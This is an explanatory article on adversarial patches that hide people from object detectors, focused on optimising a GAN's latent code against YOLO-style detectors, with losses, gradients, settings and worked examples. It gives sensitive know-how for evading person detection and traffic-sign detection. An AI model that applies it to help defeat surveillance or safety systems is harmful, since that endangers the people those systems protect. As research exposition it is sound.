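# Adversarial patches found by searching the latent space of a GAN

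## Adversarial patches, object detectors and image generators

An adversarial patch is an image that covers one region of a scene and is optimised to make a computer vision model err. Printed on a sticker, a sheet of cardboard or a T-shirt, it can make an image classifier name the wrong object or a person detector miss the person carrying it. Researchers first made such patches by optimising the pixel values directly. These pixel patches look like loud coloured noise, which people notice. Another approach searches the images that a ready-made image generator can produce, so that the patch shows, for example, a dog or a flower. The result is called a latent patch, after the latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator computes its image. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu, Kung and colleagues applied this approach to patches that people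 wear. They used the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce new images resembling a training set.

Patches grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) dates their discovery to 2014 and the first printed ones to 2016. A digital attack can change every pixel of an image file by an amount too small to see. This rarely works on paper or cloth, because printing loses fine detail, light and lenses vary, and a body bends and moves. A physical attack therefore uses a visible pattern on an area the attacker controls.

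### What an object detector outputs

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. An object detector returns any number of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around it) and a class. YOLO is a family of detectors that does this in a single pass through the network. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the output of the second version, YOLOv2. The network reduces the input image to a grid with 32 times lower resolution, and each cell of the grid holds five predictions. An image of 416 × 416 pixels gives 13 × 13 cells and 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box (the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height), an objectness probability (how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind) and one score for each class. Most candidates score low. A final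 step discards those below a confidence threshold and keeps one box where several overlap on the same object. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, works in two stages, first proposing generic boxes and then classifying what each one contains.

An attacker who wants to hide a person can lower the objectness score, which makes the box disappear, or the person score, which may leave the box under another label, such as "dog". Hu and colleagues lower the product of the two scores.

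### Average precision

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's output for one class as a single number. An evaluator sorts the predicted boxes from most to least confident and compares them with a set of reference boxes, the ground truth. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a reference box closely enough, commonly if the area the two share is at least half of the area they cover together. At each box in the sorted list, the evaluator computes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of reference boxes found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

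A lower AP means a stronger patch. Suppose the reference contains ten people and a patch leaves the detector with four correct boxes and no false ones. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.4, where the curve ends, so the AP is 40%. A false box with a higher confidence than those four would lower the AP.

People normally draw the reference boxes by hand. Thys and colleagues instead ran the detector on the images without a patch and used its boxes as the ground truth, and Hu and colleagues did the same. The AP on clean images is therefore 100% by construction. This separates the effect of the patch from the detector's ordinary mistakes, because a person the detector misses even without a patch is not counted. The figures do not measure the detector's accuracy, so they are not comparable with the AP values in its documentation. Hu and colleagues call their figure mAP, for mean average precision,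 which usually means an average over all classes, but theirs is a plain AP because it covers only the person class.

A rectangular patch over someone's chest hides part of the person whatever its pattern, so AP can fall well below 100% even if the optimisation achieved nothing. Both groups therefore also tested plain or random control patches to measure how much of the drop comes from covering the person.

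### Pixel patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced a printed patch that works in any scene. Their target was image classifiers. They defined an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ that takes a patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$. The patch they sought is the one that maximises the expected log-probability of a chosen class $\hat{y}$:

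$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Averaging over many images makes the patch universal, meaning it is designed to work on many images. Averaging over transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation, helps it work from different angles and distances. In the demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than the optimised patches.

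Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier must assign one label to a picture that may contain several things. They argued that training therefore teaches it to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than anything in the real world. So they expected a toaster patch to do little against a detector beyond adding a toaster to the list of objects.

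Thys and colleagues put the patch on the object that was to disappear. They wanted a piece of cardboard, about 40 cm on each side, that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. People are a harder target than the stop signs of earlier work, because clothes and poses vary and a person has no fixed spot for a patch. The procedure starts from random pixels and repeats four steps:

1. Run the detector over photographs of pedestrians from the INRIA dataset to find the people.
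2. Paste the current patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box, after a random rotation of up to 20 degrees and random changes of size, brightness, contrast and noise.
3. Feed the result to the detector and compute a loss, a single number that falls as the attack improves.
4. Trace that loss back through the network to the patch (backpropagation), and change the patch's pixels so as to lower it. The detector's own weights stay frozen.

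The loss is $L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$, where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the first two terms. $L_{\text{nps}}$ sums the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. $L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth transitions. $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness in the image. Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the person score, or its product with objectness, but objectness alone worked best. At a fixed confidence threshold, it cut recall to 26%, compared with 39% for the product, 78% for the person score and 87% for a patch of random noise. One of the product patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues considered this a drawback because such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose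 training data contain no teddy bears.

The teddy bear was an accident, because nothing in the loss refers to what a person would recognise in the patch. The printability term allows any colour the printer can produce, and the smoothness term turns speckle into blotches but doesn't make them form a picture. Each pixel can change in whatever direction the gradient indicates. Hu and colleagues describe the outcome as saturated colours in uncanny patterns, and Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, liken it to random noise. Brown and colleagues had already tried to disguise a patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern, and it retained much of its effectiveness. But that method ties the patch to one starting picture, whereas a generator offers a range of pictures to choose from.

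Whether the last step of the procedure is possible depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's gradients, and the attacker needs the model's weights to compute them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all; Hu and colleagues call the latter case "no-box". An attacker without any access can still optimise a patch against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model not used in the optimisation. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to detectors of a quite different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

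### Generators and latent codes

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set. In the classic form, training solves

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real image. Updates to the two networks alternate. One makes the discriminator better at separating real images from generated ones, and the next changes the generator so that the discriminator separates them less well. When this succeeds, the generator's images are hard to tell from the real ones. The discriminator has then done its work, and an attacker needs only $G$.

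The latent code is much smaller than the image. The generator that Hu and colleagues mainly used takes 120 numbers and returns a 128 × 128 pixel colour image, which has 49,152 values. A search over the code can therefore reach only a small fraction of all possible images, and training has made the images in that fraction look natural. This restriction is the image prior. It holds only for codes like those used in training, where each number usually comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training has not shaped the output for codes far outside that distribution, so the image can become incoherent.

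Two generators recur in this work. One is BigGAN, introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). It is class-conditional, meaning that it takes a class label as well as $z$, and a single network covers the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) explains that the label enters through the normalisation layers, where it adjusts the signals inside the network. It also describes BigGAN's "truncation trick", which is to draw $z$ from a normal distribution with the extremes cut off. This gives better pictures but less variety. The label is convenient for an attacker, who can fix it and search over $z$ alone, as Hu and colleagues did with the label set to a dog.

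The version of StyleGAN2 they used has no class label. It takes a code of 512 numbers and generates the kind of images it was trained on, in their case faces of anime characters. To get a different subject, the attacker has to load different weights. Its advantage is image quality. According to *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022), the original StyleGAN combined ideas from style transfer with progressive training, which begins with small images and raises the resolution in stages, and the second version reduced the visible artefacts.

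### Earlier searches of latent space

The idea of searching latent codes for adversarial images is older than its use for patches. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted errors that tell us something about a classifier, which unreadable noise does not. They trained a GAN together with an inverter $I$, a network that maps an image back to a latent code. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$ they looked for the nearest code that changes the answer:

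$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The search needs no gradients. It samples codes around $I(x)$, widens the radius step by step until some of the resulting images change the classifier's answer, and keeps the code closest to $I(x)$. A person can describe the resulting changes. For example, images whose label changed from "church" to "tower" had sharper roofs or narrower buildings. The images were small, though, consisting of handwritten digits and 64 × 64 pixel scenes, and the church-or-tower classifier was right only 71.3% of the time on unaltered images.

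Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new adversarial images instead of altering existing ones. They count any image as adversarial if people agree on what it shows and the classifier labels it as something else. They fixed the class in a class-conditional GAN, drew a random starting code and followed the classifier's gradients towards an error. One penalty applied when a coordinate of the code moved more than a small distance from its starting value, and another kept a second classifier's prediction on the intended class. Five crowd workers judged each image, since the new images had no human labels. Against two classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to small pixel changes, 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated digits succeeded, meaning that the classifier got them wrong and most workers still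 read the intended digit. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the guarantee, which covers only small changes to existing images.

Both attacks feed a complete digital image to a classifier. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), moved to objects within a scene. They took a ready-made GAN that produces company logos and used gradients to find logos that a detector reports as traffic signs. Left to itself, the search drifted to codes that gave visibly artificial logos. They therefore added a penalty on the mean $\hat\mu$ and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the numbers in the code,

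$$\log\frac{1}{\hat\sigma} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2 + \hat\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as in training. The search succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, and in 5% against a smaller single-pass detector. Between the three detectors, transfer ranged from 17% to 64%. Nine logos on ordinary office paper also drew false detections from several camera positions. Two unoptimised logos drew none, but two is a thin control.

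In all three cases the generator stays frozen during the attack, and only the latent code changes. *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which introduces PS-GAN, and *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019), which generates roadside signs, instead train the generator to produce adversarial images by including the target model's error in the GAN's training loss. A frozen generator spares the attacker that training, but it cannot adapt. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that retraining a classifier on adversarial images quickly stopped the attack of Song and colleagues, while a GAN trained against the classifier still fooled it.

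Hu and colleagues used a frozen generator. Like Kotuliak and colleagues, they worked with a ready-made GAN and the gradients of a detector, but they aimed for the opposite error, making the detector miss a person who is there. They cite PS-GAN and PhysGAN but none of the three earlier latent searches.

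## How a latent code is optimised against a detector

Hu and colleagues search for a patch by adjusting the latent code $z$ to minimise a loss that falls with the detector's confidence that an image contains people. The weights of the generator and the detector stay fixed. The attack is white-box because every step uses the detector's gradients. Apart from the generator, the procedure closely resembles the one that Thys and colleagues used for pixel patches.

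### One pass through the loop

The search starts from a random latent code, drawn from the standard normal distribution used in the generator's training, so the first patch is an ordinary generated picture. With BigGAN, the class label, usually "dog", stays fixed for the whole search. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Generate the patch $P = G(z)$.
2. Take a batch of training photographs and run the detector on them to find the people.
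3. Paste a copy of $P$ onto the clothing of every person. This turns each photograph $I$ into a patched image $I'$.
4. Run the detector on the patched images.
5. Compute the loss from the detector's scores and the smoothness of the patch.
6. Backpropagate the loss through the detector, the pasting step and the generator to obtain its gradient with respect to $z$.
7. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
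8. Clip $z$, so that no coordinate lies outside the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the norm threshold.

The method optimises a single latent code, so every person in every photograph wears the same picture, which makes it a universal patch.

Step 6 works only if the pasting in step 3 has a usable derivative. One way to write the pasting is

$$I' = (1 - M)\odot I + M \odot T(P)$$

Here $T$ resizes the patch and moves it into position, $M$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The positions come from the photograph without the patch, so they do not depend on $P$. Each pixel inside the mask is a weighted average of nearby patch pixels, and backpropagation sends the gradient to those patch pixels with the same weights. If several people wear the patch, the gradients from all copies add up. At this stage the attacker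 can also rotate or distort the copies at random to prepare the patch for printing.

The patch has to work at very different sizes. In the INRIA photographs, which Hu and colleagues resize to 416 × 416 pixels, a person's bounding box covers between 0.2% and 44.8% of the image. The smallest box contains only about 350 pixels, and the patch on it covers fewer than a hundred. According to *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), the patch takes up 20% of the bounding box, or about 30 × 40 cm on a person of normal size. Hu and colleagues do not specify whether the 20% refers to area or length, a detail needed to reproduce the attack.

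The loop can also be used against detectors of objects other than people. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used it to lower a detector's confidence in stop signs. They took the signs' positions from the dataset's labels, so they did not need to run the detector on clean images first.

### The loss

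The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}}$$

The detection loss $L_{\text{det}}$ measures how confidently the detector still finds people:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\left[D^{j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\,D^{j}_{\text{cls}}(I'_i)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $j$ runs over the boxes that the detector proposes for the patched image $I'_i$. $D^{j}_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness probability of box $j$, and $D^{j}_{\text{cls}}$ is its probability for the person class. The formula takes the highest product of these two probabilities in each image and averages over the batch.

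Lowering either factor lowers the product. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.8 scores 0.72, and halving either number brings it to 0.36. The AP for the person class drops whether the box disappears or merely changes its label, so it does not show which of the two happened. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla(D_{\text{obj}}D_{\text{cls}}) = D_{\text{cls}}\nabla D_{\text{obj}} + D_{\text{obj}}\nabla D_{\text{cls}}$$

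so each factor's gradient has the other factor as its weight. Once objectness is close to zero, the search has little reason to change the label as well.

Evidence is mixed on whether minimising the product works best. For pixel patches, Thys and colleagues found that minimising objectness alone hid more people than minimising the product. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) searched a GAN's latent space without gradients and found that objectness alone gave weaker patches. They attribute this to the product better capturing the detector's overall confidence in a person. The two studies used different kinds of patch and different search methods, so the loss may not explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues use the product without reporting a comparison.

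The second term, $L_{\text{tv}}$, is the total variation of the patch, which Thys and colleagues also used to favour smooth patterns:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d_{\text{down}}^{\,2} + d_{\text{right}}^{\,2}}$$

Here $d_{\text{down}}$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $d_{\text{right}}$ is the difference between the pixel and the one to its right. The term is zero for a patch of uniform colour and grows as edges and speckles are added.

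The weight of 0.1 is hard to interpret from the formula alone. A 128 × 128 patch has about 16,000 pixels. If neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum is about 820 and the weighted term about 82, while the detection loss cannot exceed 1. The search would then mostly smooth the patch and barely attack the detector, so a working implementation presumably divides the sum by the number of pixels.

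Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes such attacks as minimising the sum of a task loss, which penalises correct detections, and a physical loss, which keeps the pattern printable, smooth and natural. Here, $L_{\text{det}}$ is the task loss and $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the only physical loss term. Thys and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, but Hu and colleagues dropped that term. No term in the loss rewards a natural appearance, which depends instead on the generator and the norm threshold.

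An earlier or parallel version of the method seems to have had an additional loss term. *Naturally physical adversarial patch for object detectors* (Hu, 2021), a master's thesis on the same attack, describes lowering the object score and also increasing the difference between the boxes that the detector draws with and without the patch. The conference paper's loss does not include the second goal.

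### One box or all boxes

Because of the maximum in $L_{\text{det}}$, each photograph contributes only its highest-scoring box. Hu and colleagues took the maximum from Thys and colleagues and give "faster iterations" as the reason. It probably saves little time, because the detector scores all its boxes anyway and backpropagation through the network takes about as long for one box as for many. The maximum has a larger effect on which people the search tries to hide than on speed.

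In a photograph of three people whose boxes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the gradient at first comes from the 0.9 box alone. Once that score falls below the second person's, the second person's box supplies the gradient, and so on. Each step often lowers the other scores too, because all three people wear the same patch and a change that hides one person often helps to hide another. If the highest score is below the detector's confidence threshold, the detector finds nobody in the photograph.

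This approach has a weakness when one person is very hard to hide. If that person's score stays near 0.9 whatever the patch looks like, their box still has the highest score, and the photograph provides almost no useful gradient. The other two people in the photograph then have no effect on the search, even if a slightly different patch would hide them. AP counts every person, so minimising the maximum score is not quite the same as minimising AP.

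Lapid and colleagues instead add up the products for all the detected people. In the example, the loss starts at 2.2 and all three boxes influence every step. If one person is impossible to hide, the optimisation can still make progress on the others. But a photograph of a crowd can add more to the loss than a photograph of one person, whereas under the maximum each photograph contributes at most 1 before averaging. The total is also harder to interpret. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a sum of 1.2 could mean three hidden people at 0.4 each, or one visible person at 0.9 and two hidden ones at 0.15 each. An implementation must also remove duplicate boxes before adding, or a person with ten overlapping boxes will be counted ten times.

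Faster R-CNN has two stages, so it needs a different rule. According to the supplemental materials, Hu and colleagues keep only the boxes that the classifier labels "person", then compute the loss from the one of these with the highest score in the proposal stage.

### From the pixel gradient to the latent gradient

Backpropagation through the detector and the pasting step gives the pixel gradient $\nabla_P L$, which measures, for each pixel value of the patch, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The smoothness term also contributes to the gradient. An attacker making a pixel patch would use this gradient to change the pixels directly, but for a latent patch it has to pass through the generator as well.

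Let $J_G$ be the Jacobian of the generator, the matrix of its partial derivatives. It has one row for each pixel value and one column for each coordinate of $z$. A column describes how the whole picture changes when one coordinate increases slightly. A small change $\delta z$ in the code changes the patch by approximately $J_G\,\delta z$, and the loss by

$$\delta L \approx (\nabla_P L)^{\top} J_G\,\delta z = \left(J_G^{\top}\nabla_P L\right)^{\top}\delta z$$

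The gradient with respect to $z$ is the vector that multiplies $\delta z$, so

$$\nabla_z L = J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_P L$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to each latent coordinate is a sum over all pixel values. Each term multiplies how much the coordinate changes a pixel value by how much that pixel value changes the loss. For example, a coordinate that mainly darkens a generated dog's fur has a large gradient only if darker fur clearly changes the detector's output.

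For the BigGAN generator, $J_G$ has 49,152 rows and 120 columns, or about 5.9 million entries. Backpropagation computes the product $J_G^{\top}\nabla_P L$ layer by layer, without building the full matrix.

A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the code by $-\eta\nabla_z L$, and therefore changes the patch by approximately

$$\delta P \approx -\eta\,J_G J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_P L$$

A pixel attack would use $-\eta\nabla_P L$. The extra factor $J_G J_G^{\top}$ restricts each change to the patch to combinations of the 120 columns of $J_G$. Multiplying by $J_G^{\top}$ removes any part of the pixel gradient that is at right angles to all of those columns. Even if the detector would react strongly to a certain speckle, the search cannot use it unless some change to the code produces it. The generator is not linear, so the columns change as $z$ moves. The patch can therefore move far from its starting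 picture over many steps, but at each step it can move in at most 120 independent directions.

### A worked example with three pixels

A generator with two latent coordinates and three pixels is small enough to calculate by hand. Let

$$G(z) = Az, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first pixel equals $z_1$, the second equals $z_2$ and the third is always their sum. Because this generator is linear, its Jacobian is simply $A$. Suppose the pixel gradient is $(0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$. To lower the loss, the first and third pixels should become darker and the second brighter. The latent gradient is

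$$A^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-0.5\\0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2+0.1\\-0.5+0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of size 1 against this gradient changes $z$ by $(-0.3, 0.4)$ and the pixels by $(-0.3, 0.4, 0.1)$. The length of that pixel change is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16+0.01} \approx 0.51$. For comparison, a pixel attack can make a change of the same length directly against the pixel gradient. The effects on the loss, to first order, are as follows:

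| Pixel | Gradient | Latent step | Effect on loss | Pixel step | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.47 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Total | | | −0.25 | | −0.28 |

The latent step lowers the loss by 0.25 and the pixel step lowers it by 0.28. The latent step does less because it cannot change the third pixel independently of the other two, whose sum it must equal. Darkening the third pixel would lower the loss, but the latent step brightens the second pixel by more than it darkens the first. The third pixel therefore becomes brighter, which raises the loss by 0.01.

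In the worst case, the latent search cannot move. If the pixel gradient were $(1, 1, -1)$, the latent gradient would be $(1-1,\; 1-1) = (0, 0)$. A pixel attack could still lower the loss by darkening the first two pixels and brightening the third, but this generator cannot produce that combination.

The restriction has little effect in the main example because two of the three directions remain. BigGAN leaves at most 120 of 49,152 directions. The example can't be used to predict how much weaker a real latent patch will be, because that depends on how much of the detector's pixel gradient lies in those 120 directions and how those directions change during the search.

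### The chain rule in code

The usual program generates the patch again for each batch of photographs, backpropagates the loss to the latent code and updates the code. A program can also carry out the two halves of the chain rule separately, as a short PyTorch listing in the appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* does. This later paper replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which is slow to backpropagate through because it generates an image by removing noise over several steps.

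The revised version generates the patch once per pass through the dataset. It computes the gradient at the patch for every batch, adds these gradients up and backpropagates the sum through the generator once. This gives the same total gradient as backpropagating each batch separately, because all the photographs share one patch and multiplication by $J_G^{\top}$ is linear. In the paper's measurements, this raised the speed from about 1 photograph per second to about 31, but the code changes only once per pass through the dataset instead of after every batch. A GAN has less to gain from this because it generates an image in one pass through the network.

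### The update, its sign and the settings

Hu and colleagues print the update of the latent code as

$$z_t = \kappa\left(z_{t-1} + \eta\nabla L_{\text{total}}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the clipping function and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the loss $L$. Read literally, the plus sign is an error. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases, so adding it would make the detector more confident. Everything else in the paper describes minimising the loss, and the patches do lower the detector's AP. The formula should be

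$$z_t = \kappa\left(z_{t-1} - \eta\nabla_z L\right)$$

Other descriptions of the method support this reading. D'Urso and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, write the update with a minus sign and call it gradient descent. Lapid and colleagues also use a minus sign in their version, which has the same clipping but an estimated gradient. In the thesis, Hu also describes gradient descent on the latent vector. The plus sign may come from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Hu and colleagues cite as the model for their clipping. PGD is a standard attack on classifiers. It usually tries to increase the classifier's loss, so it adds the gradient.

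The clipping function treats each coordinate separately. With the default threshold of $\tau = 50$, a coordinate of 50.3 becomes 50, one of −61 becomes −50, and one of 12 stays the same. The function limits each coordinate's distance from zero, although Hu and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a limit on how far the search can move from its starting point. The starting coordinates mostly lie between −3 and 3, so the difference is minor at a threshold of 50, but it would matter at a threshold of 1 or 2.

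The printed formula also simplifies the update step. Hu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign then moves by roughly the learning rate at each update, whether the gradient is large or small. Adam changes the direction of the step in latent space, but the generator still produces the patch, so the patch can change only in ways the generator allows.

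The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training images | 614 (INRIA) |
| Batch size | 8 (4 for YOLOv4, to save memory) |
| Epochs (passes through the training images) | 1,000 |
| Optimiser | Adam, $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 |
| Default generator | BigGAN, 120 latent coordinates, 128 × 128 pixels |
| Default class | Dog |
| Default detector | YOLOv4tiny |
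| Weight of total variation | 0.1 |
| Norm threshold $\tau$ | 50 |

$\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly Adam's two running averages discount old gradients. With 614 images and batches of 8, one epoch takes about 77 updates and the whole search takes about 77,000. The learning rate falls when the loss has changed by less than 0.0001 for at least 50 epochs.

Hu and colleagues use the patch from the last epoch as the final one. D'Urso and colleagues instead keep the patch that gave the lowest stop-sign confidence on the images used for the optimisation. Keeping the best patch protects against a search that gets worse towards the end, but it could favour a patch that suits those particular images.

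The starting code affects the result too. Gradient descent follows the slope from where it begins, so different codes can lead to different pictures of a dog with different effects on the detector. To measure this, Hu and colleagues repeated the search from three starting codes without simulated distortions. In the supplemental materials they report a mean AP of 14.95% with a standard deviation of 4.44 percentage points. An attacker can run the search several times and keep the strongest patch. But if a comparison of two methods or settings uses only one patch from each, a difference of a few percentage points could be due to the starting code alone.

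## How strongly the generator keeps the patch natural

A frozen generator doesn't guarantee a natural image, because it returns an image for any latent code of 120 numbers, including codes far from those used in its training. If patches from such codes lower the detector's score, gradient descent moves the code toward them, since no term in Hu and colleagues' loss rewards a natural appearance. How natural the patch looks therefore depends on how far the code can move.

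### The codes used in training

The training codes follow a standard normal distribution. From this, Hu and colleagues conclude that the codes are densest around the origin, where every coordinate is zero, and that a code closer to the origin is more likely to give a realistic image.

A typical code has a length of about $\sqrt{120} \approx 11$, because its squared length is the sum of 120 squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average. 95% of codes have a length between 9.5 and 12.4. The largest coordinate in absolute value is usually just under 3, and much larger values are rare even over a whole training run. In one setting, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* used batches of 2,048 for about 165,000 iterations. That takes at least 40 billion coordinates, and the largest of them was probably a little under 7.

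Codes very close to the origin are rare too. The density is highest there, but the region is so small in 120 dimensions that almost no random code falls in it. A generator is therefore trained on almost no codes like these, so whether it still gives good images there has to be tested. BigGAN's truncation trick is one such test.

### Truncation and clipping

The truncation trick redraws every coordinate of the latent vector whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* shows samples for thresholds of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.04. Lower thresholds usually gave better but less varied pictures, though some of the larger models produced colour artefacts instead. Only 16% of the models tolerated truncation, compared with 60% when training included an extra penalty for similarity between filters in the same layer. This penalty makes the generator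 respond more smoothly to its input. Moving the latent vector towards the origin can therefore make the patch less natural if the generator doesn't tolerate truncation.

StyleGAN has its own version of the trick. It first converts $z$ into a second vector, $w = f(z)$, and truncation pulls this vector towards its average $\bar w$. *TopP&R* (2023), a paper on measuring the quality of generated images, gives the formula

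$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, while $\psi = 0$ gives the same average image for every code. Truncation helps, according to the paper, because a code from outside the training distribution is more likely to produce an image with artefacts.

Hu and colleagues' clipping function looks similar to BigGAN's truncation. It replaces each coordinate $z_i$ with

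$$\kappa(z)_i = \min(\max(z_i, -\tau),\, \tau)$$

Clipping sets any coordinate beyond the limit to the limit instead of redrawing it. The methods differ far more in their thresholds than in this rule. BigGAN's samples use thresholds of 2 or less, while Hu and colleagues use $\tau = 50$ and Lapid and colleagues use $\tau = 10$.

The following table shows what several thresholds allow for a code with 120 coordinates. The longest code has every coordinate at the limit, so its length is $\tau\sqrt{120}$. The last column assumes that a coordinate starts at zero and moves 0.01 in the same direction at every update.

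| Threshold $\tau$ | Coordinates of a random code beyond it | Length of the longest code allowed | Updates needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 11 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 or 6 | 22 | 200 |
| 10 | Practically none | 110 | 1,000 |
| 50 | Practically none | 548 | 5,000 |
| 100 | Practically none | 1,095 | 10,000 |

With a threshold of 1, the longest possible code is no longer than a typical training code. Thresholds of 10 and 50 allow codes 10 and 50 times as long, with coordinate values that almost certainly never occurred in training. At these settings, clipping still limits how far the code can move, but it doesn't keep the code in the region where the generator works well.

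Kotuliak and colleagues instead use a penalty on the mean and standard deviation of the code. A threshold of 10 allows a code with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, but the penalty for that code is about 47, compared with zero for a typical code. However, the penalty is close to zero for a code with one coordinate at 11 and the other 119 at zero, because its mean and standard deviation are almost right. A threshold of 3 or 4 would exclude that code, which suggests using both restrictions together.

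### How far the search can move

Hu and colleagues' search makes roughly 77,000 updates. A coordinate that moved by 0.01 in the same direction each time would travel 770 units. It would reach the limit of 50 after 5,000 updates, or about 65 of the 1,000 epochs. If the sign of the gradient changed at random between updates, the coordinate would typically end up only about 3 units from its start. Real searches lie between these two cases, and the learning rate falls once the loss stops changing. Lapid and colleagues' settings give 1,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.02, which could move a coordinate 20 units, so a coordinate can also reach their threshold of 10.

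The design of BigGAN suggests what happens to the picture when the code gets very long. The generator divides $z$ into chunks and passes each chunk to a different stage, from coarse structure to fine detail. At each stage, a normalisation layer rescales the signals by a set of gains and shifts them by a set of biases. The gains and biases are linear functions of the chunk $z_\ell$ and of a vector $c$ that represents the class:

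$$\text{gains} = A\,c + B\,z_\ell$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices fixed by training, and a similar formula gives the biases. If the coordinates in a chunk are 20 times larger than usual, their contribution $B z_\ell$ is also 20 times larger, while the contribution of the class stays the same. The signals can then grow far beyond their normal range, and the class has relatively little influence on the picture. This is an inference from the architecture, but it fits two failures that other groups observed: patches that turned black, and patches with the label "dog" that didn't look like dogs.

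### Tests of the norm threshold

Hu and colleagues tested the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength with five patches whose latent codes differed in the size of their largest coordinate. They asked ten people to rank the patches by naturalness and averaged the ranks. As the largest coordinate increased, the patches tended to look less natural and to lower the detector's AP more.

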